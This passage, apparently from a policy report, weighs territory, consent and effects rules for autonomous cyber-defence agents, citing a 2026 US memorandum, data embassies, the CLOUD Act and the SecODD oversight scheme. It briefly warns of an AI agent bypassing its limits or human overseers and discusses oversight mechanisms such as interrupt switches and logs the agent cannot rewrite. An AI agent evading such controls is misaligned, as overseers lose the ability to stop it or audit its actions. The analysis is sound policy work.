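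For a cautious government, the disagreement between France and Canada is a reason to adopt the territory rule. An agent can't settle that dispute before it acts, but it seldom needs to if it acts only within its own state's territory. The rule doesn't remove the problem entirely, because France also objects to effects on its territory. If A's agent isolates a server in A that runs a French hospital's appointment system, the hospital loses that system even though the agent followed the rule. Germany accepts that a state's exercise of authority over its own infrastructure may have unavoidable effects abroad, and asks only that the state give them due regard.

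### Three stop tests in the memorandum of August 2026

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), signed on 12 August, prompted Baldoni's proposal. It shows how hard it is to describe a national limit even for human operators. Vetted American companies in its programme may spy on or disrupt foreign criminal groups' systems, but WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026) stresses that they may not hack back on their own initiative. Two directors, from the justice and homeland security departments, oversee the programme and must approve each operation.

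If a company discovers that it has gone beyond what the directors approved, it must stop, limit what it keeps of any information it shouldn't have, and notify the government at once. The memorandum gives three examples of going too far: unintentionally targeting a US person, a system in the United States, or a system controlled by a US person. The legal term "US person" covers American citizens, permanent residents, associations made up mostly of either, and companies incorporated in the United States unless a foreign government directs and controls them.

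The three tests often give the same answer, since most machines in America belong to Americans. The table shows some cases where the tests give different answers.

| What the company has hit | Is the target a US person? | Is the system in the US? | Does a US person control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home computer of a US citizen living in Lisbon | Yes | No | Yes |
| A router in Ohio belonging to a Brazilian on a student visa | No | Yes | No |
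| An account that a US citizen in a foreign gang uses on a Moldovan company's server in Moldova | Yes | No | No |
| A server in Virginia that a foreign gang rents from an American cloud company | No, if the gang is the target | Yes | The cloud company does, in part |
| A server in Frankfurt that the same gang rents from the same company | No, if the gang is the target | No | The cloud company does, in part |

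The Frankfurt server is the most difficult of these because the memorandum doesn't define control. If an American cloud company counts as controlling every machine it rents out, operators would have to stop at a large share of the world's rented servers, where criminals like to work. If only the tenant's control counts, a contractor could disrupt equipment belonging to an American company without triggering any of the three tests. Another American company's customers might be using the same physical computer. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* adds that computer-crime law may still matter for cloud providers whose facilities the criminals use.

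An operator also cannot check all three tests in the same way. It can usually look up roughly where a server is before accessing it. But the traffic from the Lisbon computer doesn't reveal its owner's nationality, so the operator may learn this only after reading some of the files. The memorandum allows for this by requiring the company to stop when it discovers the mistake. That works tolerably well for a person who enters one machine at a time, but an autonomous agent might enter a thousand before anybody looked at the first.

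All three tests protect Americans or American soil, so a company that strays into a hospital's server in Lyon triggers none of them. The hospital still has some protection, because the programme must comply with the international obligations of the United States, Justice Department lawyers review operations that raise questions under international law, and the directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure people. But Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, note that the memorandum doesn't address operations that break the law of the country where the targeted machine is. The 2012 directive did require officials to seek that country's consent, with exceptions. WilmerHale's lawyers mention the Bahrain ruling as a sign of the legal risk in cross-border operations.

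Cooper and Chertoff also warn companies that if an AI agent used in the programme bypassed its limits or its human overseers, it would by definition be acting outside government supervision, and the company could face significant liability for the agent's actions. The programme's operating procedures were due on 11 October, but four days later DiMolfetta (2026), in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*, reported that officials were still laying the groundwork and that companies' pay and legal protection were unresolved.

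The memorandum's operators work abroad and must stop if they find themselves on a domestic system. A territory rule for defence would do the reverse, keeping a defensive agent on domestic systems and requiring it to stop if it detects that it is abroad. A country that ran both kinds of system would need to define "in the United States" and "control" the same way for both. Otherwise, both could act on some machines and neither could act on others.

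### Government systems on foreign soil

Governments increasingly keep their own systems in other countries, and a strict territory rule bars the agent from defending those systems. In 2020, Israel asked whether a government has a sovereign interest in protecting its data on cloud servers abroad, but left the question open. The Dutch government had observed a year earlier that cloud data often moves, and that people can't always trace where it has gone.

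One person may have authority over a machine and another over the data on it, and the examples below divide that authority in different ways.

#### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Until February 2022, Ukrainian law required government data to be kept on servers inside the country. Parliament changed the law on 17 February, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion. Microsoft, which helped move the data, later reported that an early Russian missile strike had targeted a government data centre, and that within ten weeks Ukraine had transferred many of its most important systems and records to the cloud. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland to take copies of government registers out of the country.

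In an arrangement like this, the cloud company may repair, move or switch off the physical machine, and the country where it stands may regulate or seize it under its own law. As a tenant, Ukraine may read, change and delete its data, but an ordinary rental contract does not give Ukraine immunity from the local police.

Under a territory rule, a Ukrainian agent would have lost its authority over each register as soon as the working copy crossed the border. Officials moved the data because Ukrainian territory had become the most dangerous place to keep it, and they needed to defend it just as quickly after the move.

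#### Estonia's data embassy

Estonia planned for the same danger in peacetime. Under a treaty signed in 2017, it keeps copies of important state records, including its population and land registers, in a data centre owned by the government of Luxembourg. The treaty makes Estonia's premises there inviolable, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's permission. Estonia's data and systems there are immune from search, seizure and court orders against property. People call the site a data embassy, although no diplomats work there. The two countries needed a special treaty because ordinary diplomatic law was not written for data centres.

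Estonia may therefore act on both the data and its own equipment. Luxembourg supplies the building, electricity and physical security, and has given up much of the authority that a state normally has over machines on its soil. The site is still the host state's territory, as is true of ordinary embassies. A strict territory rule would therefore stop Estonia's agent from repairing a server that Luxembourg has promised not to touch. The treaty binds only the two countries. If a third state attacked the server, Estonia would have to rely on general international law, probably on the Tallinn experts' view that interfering with government functions violates sovereignty. That view doesn't seem to depend on where the server is.

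Permission to keep a system in a country need not include permission to use it against others. Italy's 2021 position is that a state may not conduct cyber operations from another state's territory without that state's express authorisation. Italian officials probably had hostile operations in mind, and applying the rule to a password reset would be odd. But an agent running in Luxembourg that sent disruptive traffic to a command server in a third country would involve Luxembourg in an operation it had not agreed to.

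#### Newer data-embassy laws

Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Other countries have tried to offer the arrangement more widely through legislation. A 2018 Bahraini decree lets data that foreign customers store in Bahraini data centres remain under the law and courts of the customers' own countries. In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft "Global AI Hub Law" that proposes several kinds of data centre. One kind would be reserved for a foreign government under an agreement between the two states, while others would let companies host customers' data under a foreign country's law.

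Under the Bahraini scheme, foreign law governs who may read or demand the data, but the data-centre company still runs the machine and Bahrain can still regulate the building. The scheme therefore settles less about what an agent may do than Estonia's treaty does. A customer's government could lawfully order the agent to delete a stolen file, but the agent might need the company's permission to replace the underlying software. The Saudi model for governments would be closer to Estonia's, though the details would depend on each agreement.

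#### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

An American lawsuit concerned whether data belongs to the place where it is stored. In 2013, federal investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for a customer's emails, which Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft's staff could have retrieved them without leaving the United States, but the company refused, arguing that an American warrant didn't cover data held abroad. A federal appeals court agreed in 2016. It reasoned that the statute authorising such warrants protected the privacy of stored messages, and that any invasion of this privacy would happen in Dublin, where Microsoft would seize the messages on the government's behalf.

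The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under American jurisdiction to preserve or hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

Irish law still governs the machine in Dublin, and American police may not go in and take it. Microsoft may operate the machine, and the customer may change the messages. An American court can make Microsoft disclose the data, although the company may object in some cases if disclosure would break another country's law. Congress thus made disclosure depend on the provider's control of the data rather than on where the data is stored. But the CLOUD Act covers only preserving and handing over information, so an American agent couldn't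 rely on it to disable an account or delete malware in Dublin.

### Attackers who rent servers at home

Attackers can exploit a territorial limit as well as evade it. The US National Security Agency gathers intelligence on foreign networks, but American law tightly restricts what it may collect at home, to protect people in the United States from government surveillance. Foreign attackers have responded by renting American servers. In March 2021, Microsoft revealed that a Chinese group it called Hafnium was breaking into organisations' mail servers, mainly from virtual machines leased in the United States. The Russian intelligence officers who had broken into American agencies through the software company SolarWinds in 2020 also tended to use servers in the same country as each victim, which made their connections look ordinary.

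General Paul Nakasone, then head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command, told senators the same month that foreign attackers knew about this blind spot. They could rent a server in the United States, use it and move on before investigators got a warrant. To address the renting itself, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to write rules requiring cloud companies to check the identities of their foreign customers. The department proposed such rules in 2024.

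Hafnium exploited a limit that kept certain agencies out of domestic networks, whereas a territory rule would keep defensive agents inside national territory, so the rule itself is not to blame. Under that rule, the rented servers would have been within an American agent's outer limit, though the agent could have touched them only if domestic law also allowed it. But attackers who knew that A's agents always stopped at the border would adapt to this limit too, by renting servers abroad, as the attacker in the ministry's case has done in country D.

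### Replies from the territorial side

Supporters of the territory rule can accept most of these cases without giving it up. Their simplest answer is to keep important systems at home. If a ministry requires its provider to use data centres in A, the agent can defend all of the ministry's mail. Many countries already require this for some data. It also addresses Dutch concerns about data moving between countries, because the provider must promise not to move it. But Ukraine's experience is strong evidence against requiring this everywhere. A small country that can't protect its data centres from missiles would have to give up its safest option, keeping systems abroad, to give its agent a clear limit.

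A better reply is to let states extend the limit by agreement. The border matters because another state has authority on the other side of it, so the objection disappears if that state agrees. Luxembourg's treaty with Estonia could carry a clause allowing Estonia's agent to work on Estonia's systems there. There would be few such agreements, and governments could publish them, so outsiders could check them much more easily than thousands of private contracts. Ukraine would have had trouble negotiating one in a week, but it could have signed one with a neighbour years earlier. The amended rule still starts from territory, but it now relies partly on consent from the host state instead of the machine's owner.

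Those who favour a territorial limit also see little difficulty in the CLOUD Act. Congress reached the data in Dublin through a company that American courts already had power over, so the Act still depends on a territorial link, though to the company rather than the machine. This is fair as a matter of law, but it does little to reassure a government that rents servers in its own capital from an American provider, since a foreign court may be able to demand data that has never left the country.

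Supporters can point out that when attackers rent servers just across the border, the rule only stops the agent from acting alone. A person can still ring the hosting company in D, ask D's police for help or seek authority for an operation there. This takes time, and the attack may continue meanwhile. Whether the delay matters depends on how much the agent can do on its own side of the border, which in the ministry's case is little.

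### The six machines under a territory rule

| Machine | Where it stands | May the agent act without a human decision? | Under the consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hijacked ministry laptop | A | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Virtual machine with the mail | B | No, unless B has agreed | Yes, within the contract |
| 3. Physical computer beneath it | B | No, unless B has agreed | Only if the provider has agreed |
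| 4. Hijacked home router | A | Yes, if A's law allows it | No |
| 5. Hijacked home router | C | No | No |
| 6. Command server | D | No | No |

The agent can isolate the laptop, as before, but only because the employee is in the country. If the employee had taken it to a conference in C, it would have been outside the agent's limit. Under the consent rule, the ministry's permission would still have covered it there.

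The agent may not act on the mail server without approval, although that is the machine it most needs to defend. The ministry has the right to shut the intruder out, the provider in B would welcome it, and nobody else there has reason to object. Yet the agent has to wake someone before it can block the two routers' addresses on the server, and the attacker goes on copying mailboxes in the meantime.

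The agent may be able to work around this if the ministry keeps its directory of staff accounts on a machine in A. It can then disable the stolen account there, and the server in B will refuse new logins, though a session that is already open might continue until somebody ends it on the server. If the directory is also in B, the agent can't disable the account. The rule is meant to protect other countries from A's software, but it would also make the ministry's defence depend on where an administrator installed the directory.

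The territory rule is more permissive than the consent rule about the router in A. If A's law allowed it, the agent could enter the router without asking the family that owns it and delete the malware, which would close one of the attacker's two paths into the mail server. The attacker would still have the router in C, so the copying might continue. The agent would also have no power to change a setting on the ministry's own mail server.

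An agreement with B would fix the worst of these problems by bringing the virtual machine inside the limit. It wouldn't settle whether the agent could inspect the physical computer, because B's government can waive its own objection but would have to pass a law to override those of the provider and the other tenants. The agreement also wouldn't help the household in A, because A's lawmakers could still decide on the household's behalf whether the ministry's software may change its router.

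## The view that effects matter more than location

Deleting the malware from a hijacked home router is about as risky in country A as in country C. An effects rule would therefore treat the ministry's two routers alike, because it is based only on an action's likely harm and how easy the action is to reverse.

Suppose a regional ambulance service runs an autonomous defensive agent. The agent detects unusual traffic from the server that dispatchers use to assign ambulances, and isolates the server. The traffic came from a new backup program. The dispatchers switch to paper and radio, and an ambulance reaches a man having a heart attack twelve minutes late. The ambulance service owns the server and keeps it in its own basement, so both a consent rule and a territory rule let the agent isolate it without asking anyone.

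A week later, an intruder copies the staff's home addresses to an online storage folder in another country and posts a link that lets anyone open or edit the folder. The agent finds the link and could move the file to the folder's bin, where anyone with the link can restore it for thirty days. Both rules require the agent to wake somebody first, and strangers download the addresses while it waits.

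These rules let the agent take the dangerous action alone but restrict the nearly harmless one. In the ambulance case, the agent can reconnect the server with one command, but that doesn't undo the patient's twelve-minute wait. An effects rule therefore has to cover whether the consequences are reversible, as well as the command.

### The strategic case for leaving home

Some American strategists object to fixed boundaries for a different reason. In their book *Cyber Persistence Theory*, Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett start from the way networks are built. Almost any computer on the internet can reach almost any other, so rival states are in contact all the time and can't withdraw behind a frontier. Software also keeps changing, and each change may introduce a weakness that someone else finds first. Harknett (2023), in *How Strategy Must Align to Strategic Environments*,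 accepts that a state can defend itself in these conditions, but "only in the moment", because stopping one attack hardly reduces the attacker's capacity for the next. For example, after the ministry's agent blocks two routers within a second, the attacker can hijack two more.

The usual alternative to defence is deterrence, which means threatening a response severe enough that nobody attacks. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, think deterrence has probably prevented cyber attacks as damaging as an armed attack. They think it has failed below that level, because operations against the United States grew in number and sophistication during the years the country relied on it. A state that responds only after an attack also gives up what they call the initiative, because it lets the attacker choose the time, the target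 and the weakness to exploit.

Small losses can add up to a large one. In their essay for Chesney, Smeets and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*, Fischerkeller and Harknett cite a United Nations panel's 2019 estimate that North Korea had raised $2 billion for its weapons programmes by stealing from banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. No single theft was likely to start a war, but together the thefts weakened the sanctions meant to stop those programmes.

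In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement, which calls for operating continuously to find and exploit adversaries' weaknesses before they exploit American ones. That year, the Pentagon's cyber strategy introduced "defend forward", a policy of disrupting hostile activity "at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. The National Interest's *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative* explains that "forward" refers to both place and time, meaning that American forces act beyond the Pentagon's networks and try to act before the adversary does. The article credits the approach with disrupting Russian interference in the 2018 and 2020 elections and damaging the infrastructure behind the Trickbot malware. The policy still has support in the Pentagon. In September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week,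 sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a new strategy emphasising offensive operations and AI.

Critics doubt that the policy makes anyone safer. The Atlantic Council (2022) warned that a faster pace of operations could lead to more reckless behaviour. A Cato Institute analysis of cyber actions between 2000 and 2016 found that attacks neither provoked more attacks nor deterred them. It argued that the more offensive American policy raised the risk of escalation without making operations more effective. Supporters reply that the feared escalation hasn't happened. But if escalation was already rare before 2018, its absence since then is weak evidence that the policy is safe.

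The strategic argument supports operating outside one's own networks, but the usual rule already permits that if a person makes the decision. A consent rule would also permit "hunt forward" missions, one of the policy's main forms, in which American teams look for intruders on partner countries' networks at the partners' invitation. The argument counts against the usual rule only if human approval is too slow for a state to keep the initiative, and campaigns against election interference or a criminal botnet don't show that it is. The argument also leaves open how much harm an autonomous agent may do to a bystander.

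### Harm, necessity and proportion

In *Active Cyber Defense*, Denning and Strawser address the moral question by comparing cyber defence with air defence. A system that shoots down rockets may drop debris on the people below. They consider this permissible if the system exposes those people to a small risk to protect many more from a much greater one. They apply the same test whether the people below live in the defender's country or another, because they are concerned with the rights of everyone who isn't fighting.

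On this view, any harm a defence causes must be necessary to stop the attack, because otherwise it is only punishment, and it must be proportionate to the harm it prevents. Defenders must not harm bystanders deliberately. If they foresee harm to bystanders as a side effect, the harm they prevent must outweigh it. A defence is not justified if nobody can estimate the harm it will cause.

Many cyber defences are easy to justify on this view, since discarding a hostile message usually hurts no one. Denning and Strawser would sometimes let a defender shut down an innocent person's hijacked computer, because the loss is temporary and affects property, and the state can pay compensation afterwards. They warn that some computers run life-support equipment or power grids, where a shutdown could kill.

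Supporters of this view cite the FBI's 2011 operation against Coreflood, a botnet of more than two million computers, as a nearly harmless action outside a state's own networks. Under a court order, a non-profit organisation replaced the attackers' command servers with its own, which told the malware to stop running. The owners of the infected computers hadn't agreed to this, but their machines otherwise worked as before. Officials chose not to delete the malware remotely, partly because they feared unexpected damage.

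Denning and Strawser apply the same test to automation. If an attack is about to make a power generator explode, they prefer an automatic block that works to a human decision that comes too late. But if automating a defence creates too great a risk of unjustified harm, they would keep a person in charge even if this made the defence useless. Most advocates of machine-speed defence would find that requirement hard to accept. It applies equally to the ambulance service's own server.

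Adams, Aitel and colleagues (2021) judge attackers by similar standards in *Responsible Cyber Offense*. They compare two spying campaigns that both entered foreign computers without permission. In the SolarWinds campaign, Russian officers used only a few of the backdoors, or hidden entrances, they had planted and disabled almost all the others. In the Microsoft mail server campaign, Chinese operatives put backdoors on any vulnerable server they could find and protected them with easily guessed passwords, so criminals could get in too. A location rule would treat the two campaigns alike, but Adams and colleagues regard the Russian one as much more responsible.

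Under one proposal, states would test their tools before use, choose targets carefully and keep criminals out of their backdoors. They would also avoid sensitive machines, such as medical devices, even as stepping stones to another target. Political leaders would authorise operations and be able to review a log of what the operators did. DGAP, a German foreign-policy institute, notes that governments still have no commonly accepted framework for judging whether a cyber attack is responsible.

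Adams and colleagues' discussion of automation is mainly about worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another. They argue that in almost all cases "a smarter worm is a safer and more responsible worm". They say a worm should have clear boundaries on where it can go, a switch that lets its operator stop it at any time, and checks that keep it from acting on a prohibited target.

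This was sensible advice for a worm whose intelligence consisted of extra checks. It is less suited to agents that choose their own steps, since *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* warns that their behaviour becomes harder to predict and audit as they gain autonomy. A more capable agent may be better at recognising a hospital's network, but also better at finding an unexpected way into it. Even this proposal, which mostly concerns harm, limits where the software may go.

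### SecODD and the self-driving car

US Army commanders already decide which operational risks the Army's AI agents may handle, according to TechRadar's *US Army trains AI agents for cyber missions*. The October 2026 SecODD proposal by Kang and colleagues shows how an organisation could write down such decisions.

The idea comes from self-driving cars. Their makers state the conditions in which a car may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, and engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. SecODD does the same for a defensive agent, using four kinds of condition: the type of system or account (A), the time (T), the sensitivity of the data (D) and the response (P). The agent's domain is a set of permitted combinations of the four:

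ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

The sample policy, for instance, allows the agent to isolate test machines, but not if they hold sensitive personal data or while the organisation is moving data or doing maintenance. It also forbids the agent from cancelling every user's credentials at once.

An exception can temporarily widen the domain. A severe ransomware warning, combined with a recent check that the system is trustworthy, may let the agent isolate a machine it would normally have to leave alone. This is risky because a false ransomware alarm causes a wrongful isolation in one of the proposal's own test cases. To address that case, Kang and colleagues would require two independent signs of ransomware before the agent isolates anything.

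The agent is always in one of four states. In the first, it may only advise. In the second, it may take steps that it can reverse within a set time. In the third, it may also take more serious steps that people have authorised beforehand and must review afterwards. In the fourth, it has halted and keeps as little authority as possible.

Kang and colleagues would allow autonomy only where actions are bounded, interruptible, recoverable and reconstructable. An action is bounded if it falls within the declared domain. It is interruptible if a qualified person could understand and override it in time. Warnings don't count as oversight if nobody can act on them fast enough. SecODD expresses interruptibility as a probability, which the organisation estimates from records of how quickly staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channel works and who is on call.

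To make actions recoverable, staff must rehearse the steps for undoing them, and the agent loses its authority if a rehearsal fails. Serious actions that staff can't simply undo need a documented fallback. Investigators can reconstruct an action if the agent's inputs, software version and commands go into a log that the agent can't rewrite.

After an incident, SecODD scores the responsibility of the organisation that deployed the agent:

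L = α × (1 if the action was outside the domain, otherwise 0) + β × (1 − P) + γ × (1 if the organisation broke the safe-harbour conditions, otherwise 0)

The safe harbour is a list of seven conditions, including independent testing and timely incident reports, that an organisation can use as evidence of due care, but it doesn't give legal immunity. The organisation or its regulator chooses the weights α, β and γ. If each weight is 1, an action scores 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.1 when it falls outside the domain, staff had a 90% chance of stopping it, and the safe-harbour conditions were met.

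None of these terms measures the damage. An agent would get the same score for wrongly isolating a printer as for wrongly isolating the ambulance server, if the other facts were the same. Kang and colleagues say the score isn't meant for calculating damages. People consider harm earlier, when they decide which actions to put in the domain, so the protection depends on how well they foresee it.

Kang and colleagues' other test case shows how much harm an internal action can do. Maintenance throws a clock out of step, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and cancels credentials across the organisation before alerting anyone. Kang and colleagues would not let the agent do this under its normal authority, and would have it slow down logins or ask for extra proof of identity instead. They worked through both cases on paper,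 so it isn't yet clear how well the scheme would work in a real security team.

In their July 2026 paper on power grids, Yazdinejad and colleagues also set limits in advance and require records that outsiders can audit. But under their "autonomy envelope", exceeding any one threshold is enough to restrict the agent, so a very low risk can't make up for a large effect on somebody else's network.

Their separate trigger for actions that affect networks other people run is stricter still, and moving the ambulance service's stolen file to the bin would probably set it off. SecODD's definition has no such condition, so an organisation could in principle authorise that step beforehand. But SecODD's sample policy also forbids changes that affect several tenants at once. Both schemes are therefore based on risk but add restrictions near the limits of the organisation's authority.

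A grid operator can calculate how isolating its own substation would affect its own customers, but it knows less about the neighbouring grid. Yazdinejad and colleagues would therefore have operators agree beforehand on acceptable automatic actions and notify their neighbours when one might affect them. Such agreements would give each operator more information as well as permission to act.

### What an agent can know about other people's machines

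Supporters of a location rule can object that an effects rule requires the agent to predict harm, and the agent usually knows least about systems its owner doesn't run. On the ministry's own network, the agent can consult a list of machines, a maintenance calendar and the backups, and find out who to call. SecODD relies on all of these. For the router in C, the agent may have only an address and a guess at the model.

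The storage folder looked harmless only because nothing else in the example depended on it. Suppose the intruder had hijacked the folder from a small clinic, whose software copies every change to its other computers. Moving a file might then disrupt the clinic in ways the ambulance service couldn't foresee. Denning and Strawser's own principles would rule out the action, because the defender can't estimate the harm. If most external actions fail for this reason, location would serve as a proxy for whether the defender can estimate the harm. An effects rule would then often lead to the same decisions as a location rule, which is much easier to apply.

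An agent could learn more about foreign systems by spying on them in advance. The political scientist Joshua Rovner argues, in the roundtable that Chesney and colleagues introduced, that defending forward requires more ambitious intelligence collection. But entering a household's router to find out whether it is safe to change is itself an action outside the state's own networks, and the household may object to that as well as to the change.

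If the agent mistakes a backup program for an attack, it will probably also overestimate the harm it is preventing, and so accept more damage than it should. A location check doesn't depend on the agent's estimate of how serious the attack is.

Those who favour an effects rule can answer that the agent should then be tested on knowledge directly, by asking whether it has a current record of what the machine does, whether somebody has tried the action on the same kind of machine, and whether the agent can tell quickly if the action has gone wrong. Ownership is an unreliable guide to the answers. Organisations lose track of old servers, and the ambulance service's agent knew nothing about a new backup program in its own basement. To learn about systems they do not own, the service could open its own account with the storage company and practise moving files, and a ministry could buy the same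 model of router and test a repair on it. Adams and colleagues similarly recommend testing tools on practice networks that imitate real ones.

This answer shows that location shouldn't be enough to permit a risky internal action. It gives less support for letting the agent act outside the state's networks. Testing a router model shows how it behaves, but not what a particular household has connected to its router. In the Coreflood operation, people analysed the malware and the effects of the stop command, then obtained a court order, before the replacement servers sent any commands automatically. The operation is strong evidence that software can safely carry out an external action that people have studied and approved, but weak evidence that an agent could choose such an action by itself.

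Outside the owner's networks, a rule based on effects works best when people have approved a specific action beforehand. If the agent encounters an unfamiliar machine there during an attack, it should need human approval before acting, because the machine's location is still a reasonable guide to how little information the agent has about it.

Better knowledge wouldn't satisfy every government, either. France would still object to a slight effect on its territory, even if the agent had forecast it correctly. A foreign government also has no easy way to check what an agent had forecast. SecODD's logs could help, but only if the agent's government shared them.

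### The six machines under an effects rule

| Machine | Likely harm, and how easily somebody could undo it | May the agent act without a human decision? | Consent rule | Territory rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hijacked ministry laptop, in A | One employee can't use it until somebody reconnects it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Virtual machine with the mail, in B | Little for blocking the stolen account and two addresses; much more for shutting the server down | Yes for the blocks; usually no for a shutdown | Yes, within the contract | No, unless B has agreed |
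| 3. Physical computer beneath it, in B | Unknown, and other tenants depend on it | No | Only if the provider has agreed | No, unless B has agreed |
| 4. Hijacked home router, in A | Probably little if people have tested the repair; otherwise unknown | Only a repair that people have tested and approved | No | Yes, if A's law allows it |
| 5. Hijacked home router, in C | The same | The same | No | No |
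| 6. Command server, in D | Unknown, and it may serve other people too | No | No | No |

Under the effects rule, the agent can shut the intruder out of the mail server immediately, as it can under the consent rule. The location of the data centre doesn't matter. The effects rule is stricter about shutting down the server, even if the ministry agreed to this in advance, because a shutdown would cut off the whole ministry's mail.

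Whether to shut down the mail server could depend on the time of day and what the mailboxes contain. A shutdown at ten in the morning would interrupt thousands of people's work. Few would notice one at three in the morning, and if the stolen mail named confidential informants, waiting for approval could be more dangerous than shutting the server down. SecODD could allow for this by permitting a shutdown only at night and only for certain kinds of data, but somebody would have to think of those conditions before the attack.

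The agent can identify the command server's address but may not know what else the machine does. The attacker might have rented only part of it, or hijacked it from a business that still uses it. The agent can report the server to the hosting company while a person considers more forceful action.

The effects rule differs most from the others in the case of the routers. It would let the agent repair a router on either side of the border without the household's consent, if people had tested and approved the repair. But the repair may require a restart, and if an elderly resident's emergency alarm depends on the router's connection, the alarm would stop working for a minute or two. The agent probably couldn't find out about the alarm beforehand in either country.

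## Whether rented cloud and shared infrastructure count as a state's own

So far, the ministry's mail server has counted as two machines, a virtual machine that the ministry runs and the physical computer beneath it, which belongs to the provider in country B. An agent that has to choose a particular action needs a finer division. A rented server has several layers, and what the ministry has rented determines which layers it controls and which the provider controls.

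### The layers of a rented server

The lowest layer is the data-centre building, with its power supply and cooling, and the next is the physical computer inside it. A program called a hypervisor divides that computer's memory and processing time among the tenants, giving each one a virtual machine isolated from the others. The ministry installs a mail application on its virtual machine. The application has staff accounts, which hold the messages.

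| Layer | Who owns it | Who controls it | What the ministry's agent could do there without affecting another customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | The provider or its landlord | The provider | Nothing |
| Physical computer | The provider | The provider | Nothing |
| Hypervisor | The provider or a software company | The provider | Use the provider's control panel to stop, copy or disconnect the ministry's own virtual machine |
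| Virtual machine | The provider, which rents it out | The ministry | Isolate, repair or rebuild it, or block addresses |
| Mail application | A software company, which licenses it | The ministry | Change its settings or shut it down |
| Accounts | The ministry | The ministry | Disable them or end their open sessions |
| Data | Mostly the ministry | The ministry, though the provider keeps the disks | Lock, move or restore messages |

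Ownership is a poor guide for the agent here, because the ministry owns almost nothing in the table yet controls everything from the virtual machine upwards. The US standards agency NIST divides control at the same point. Under its definition, which InterPARES Trust reproduces, a customer who rents basic infrastructure controls the operating system, storage and applications, and perhaps a few network settings, but not the underlying infrastructure.

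The agent doesn't control the hypervisor, but can still get it to disconnect the ministry's virtual machine by sending an order through the provider's control panel. The provider's software checks that the virtual machine belongs to the ministry and then carries out the order. The agent could also try to disconnect the machine by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor, but that would mean breaking into a program that every tenant on that computer depends on. A limit that only listed layers would have to allow both methods or forbid both, so it also has to specify which actions are permitted.

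### From a bare machine to a finished service

Liu, Tong and colleagues explain in *NIST Cloud Computing Reference Architecture* (2011) that responsibility for control and security shifts between customer and provider depending on the type of service. A customer can rent infrastructure such as a virtual machine, a platform on which to run its own programs, or a finished application. Some providers also rent out whole physical computers. The table shows who could change each layer if the ministry kept its mail on a physical computer, on a virtual machine or in a finished e-mail service.

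| Layer | Whole physical computer | Virtual machine | Finished e-mail service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Physical computer | Ministry, except for repairs | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Ministry, if it uses one | Provider | Provider |
| Virtual machine or operating system | Ministry | Ministry | Provider |
| Mail application | Ministry | Ministry | Provider, though the ministry can change some settings |
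| Accounts | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry, but the provider's system checks each login |
| Data | Ministry | Ministry | Ministry, using the provider's tools |

If the ministry rents an entire computer, its agent could erase everything on it and start again without disturbing anyone else, because the machine has no other tenants. If the ministry uses a ready-made email service instead, the agent couldn't isolate the mail server, and could block the two hijacked routers only if the service offered a setting for that.

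For the attack on the ministry's mail, the difference would be fairly small. The intruder has a stolen password, and the agent can disable the account under any of the three arrangements. If the intruder had come in through a flaw in the mail software, an agent on a virtual machine could isolate it or install a repair. With a finished service, the ministry would have to wait for the provider. (The wait might be short, since the provider has many other customers to protect and can repair the software for all of them at once.)

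### Systems the Pentagon rents

The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede in their 2018 doctrine that the Pentagon has no direct authority over the companies that supply many of the leased services in its own network. They also note that the Pentagon relies on cloud services, undersea cables and leased channels on foreign satellites.

The standing order to defend the network can authorise American forces to repair a leased system, but it can't oblige the company that owns the system to let them in. To address this, the Joint Chiefs relied on protective measures defined and understood by both the department and industry, which in practice largely means contracts.

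In February 2024, the US Department of Defense issued a memorandum on cloud contracts (DoD, 2024). Every contract had to state the boundary of the system that the department had approved for use, explain how the provider and the department's defenders would notify each other of incidents, and specify the data that the provider must hand over for defence. The memorandum was due to expire after a year, and the department was supposed to move its contents into permanent instructions by then.

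The memorandum's main table lists about thirty defensive tasks and who may perform them. Either the department or a company may remove malware or respond to incidents. Only the department may watch the points where its network connects to commercial clouds, and only its approved security teams may decide how serious an incident is. These rules are the same whether the department rents infrastructure, platforms or finished applications, and vary only with the sensitivity of the data. Traffic for the least sensitive systems need not pass through those connection points.

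The table allocates responsibility in the same way for every type of service, although the type greatly affects what a customer can do. A team can therefore be responsible for a task that it has no technical means of carrying out. One instruction about monitoring does distinguish between types of service. If the department's security team is able to search for signs of attack that come from secret intelligence, it must do so itself on rented infrastructure and platforms. The instruction leaves out finished applications, probably because the team seldom has enough access to them.

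A later guide, DoD (2025), covers how the department's system owners, its defenders and the cloud providers should cooperate when an incident happens. It distinguishes two jobs: protecting the department's network from trouble that arrives through an outside cloud, and protecting the missions that use the cloud.

### The 2023 intrusion into government mail

In May 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email that American government departments kept in Microsoft's cloud. The *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an official panel of government and industry members, describes what Microsoft and its customers could each do about it.

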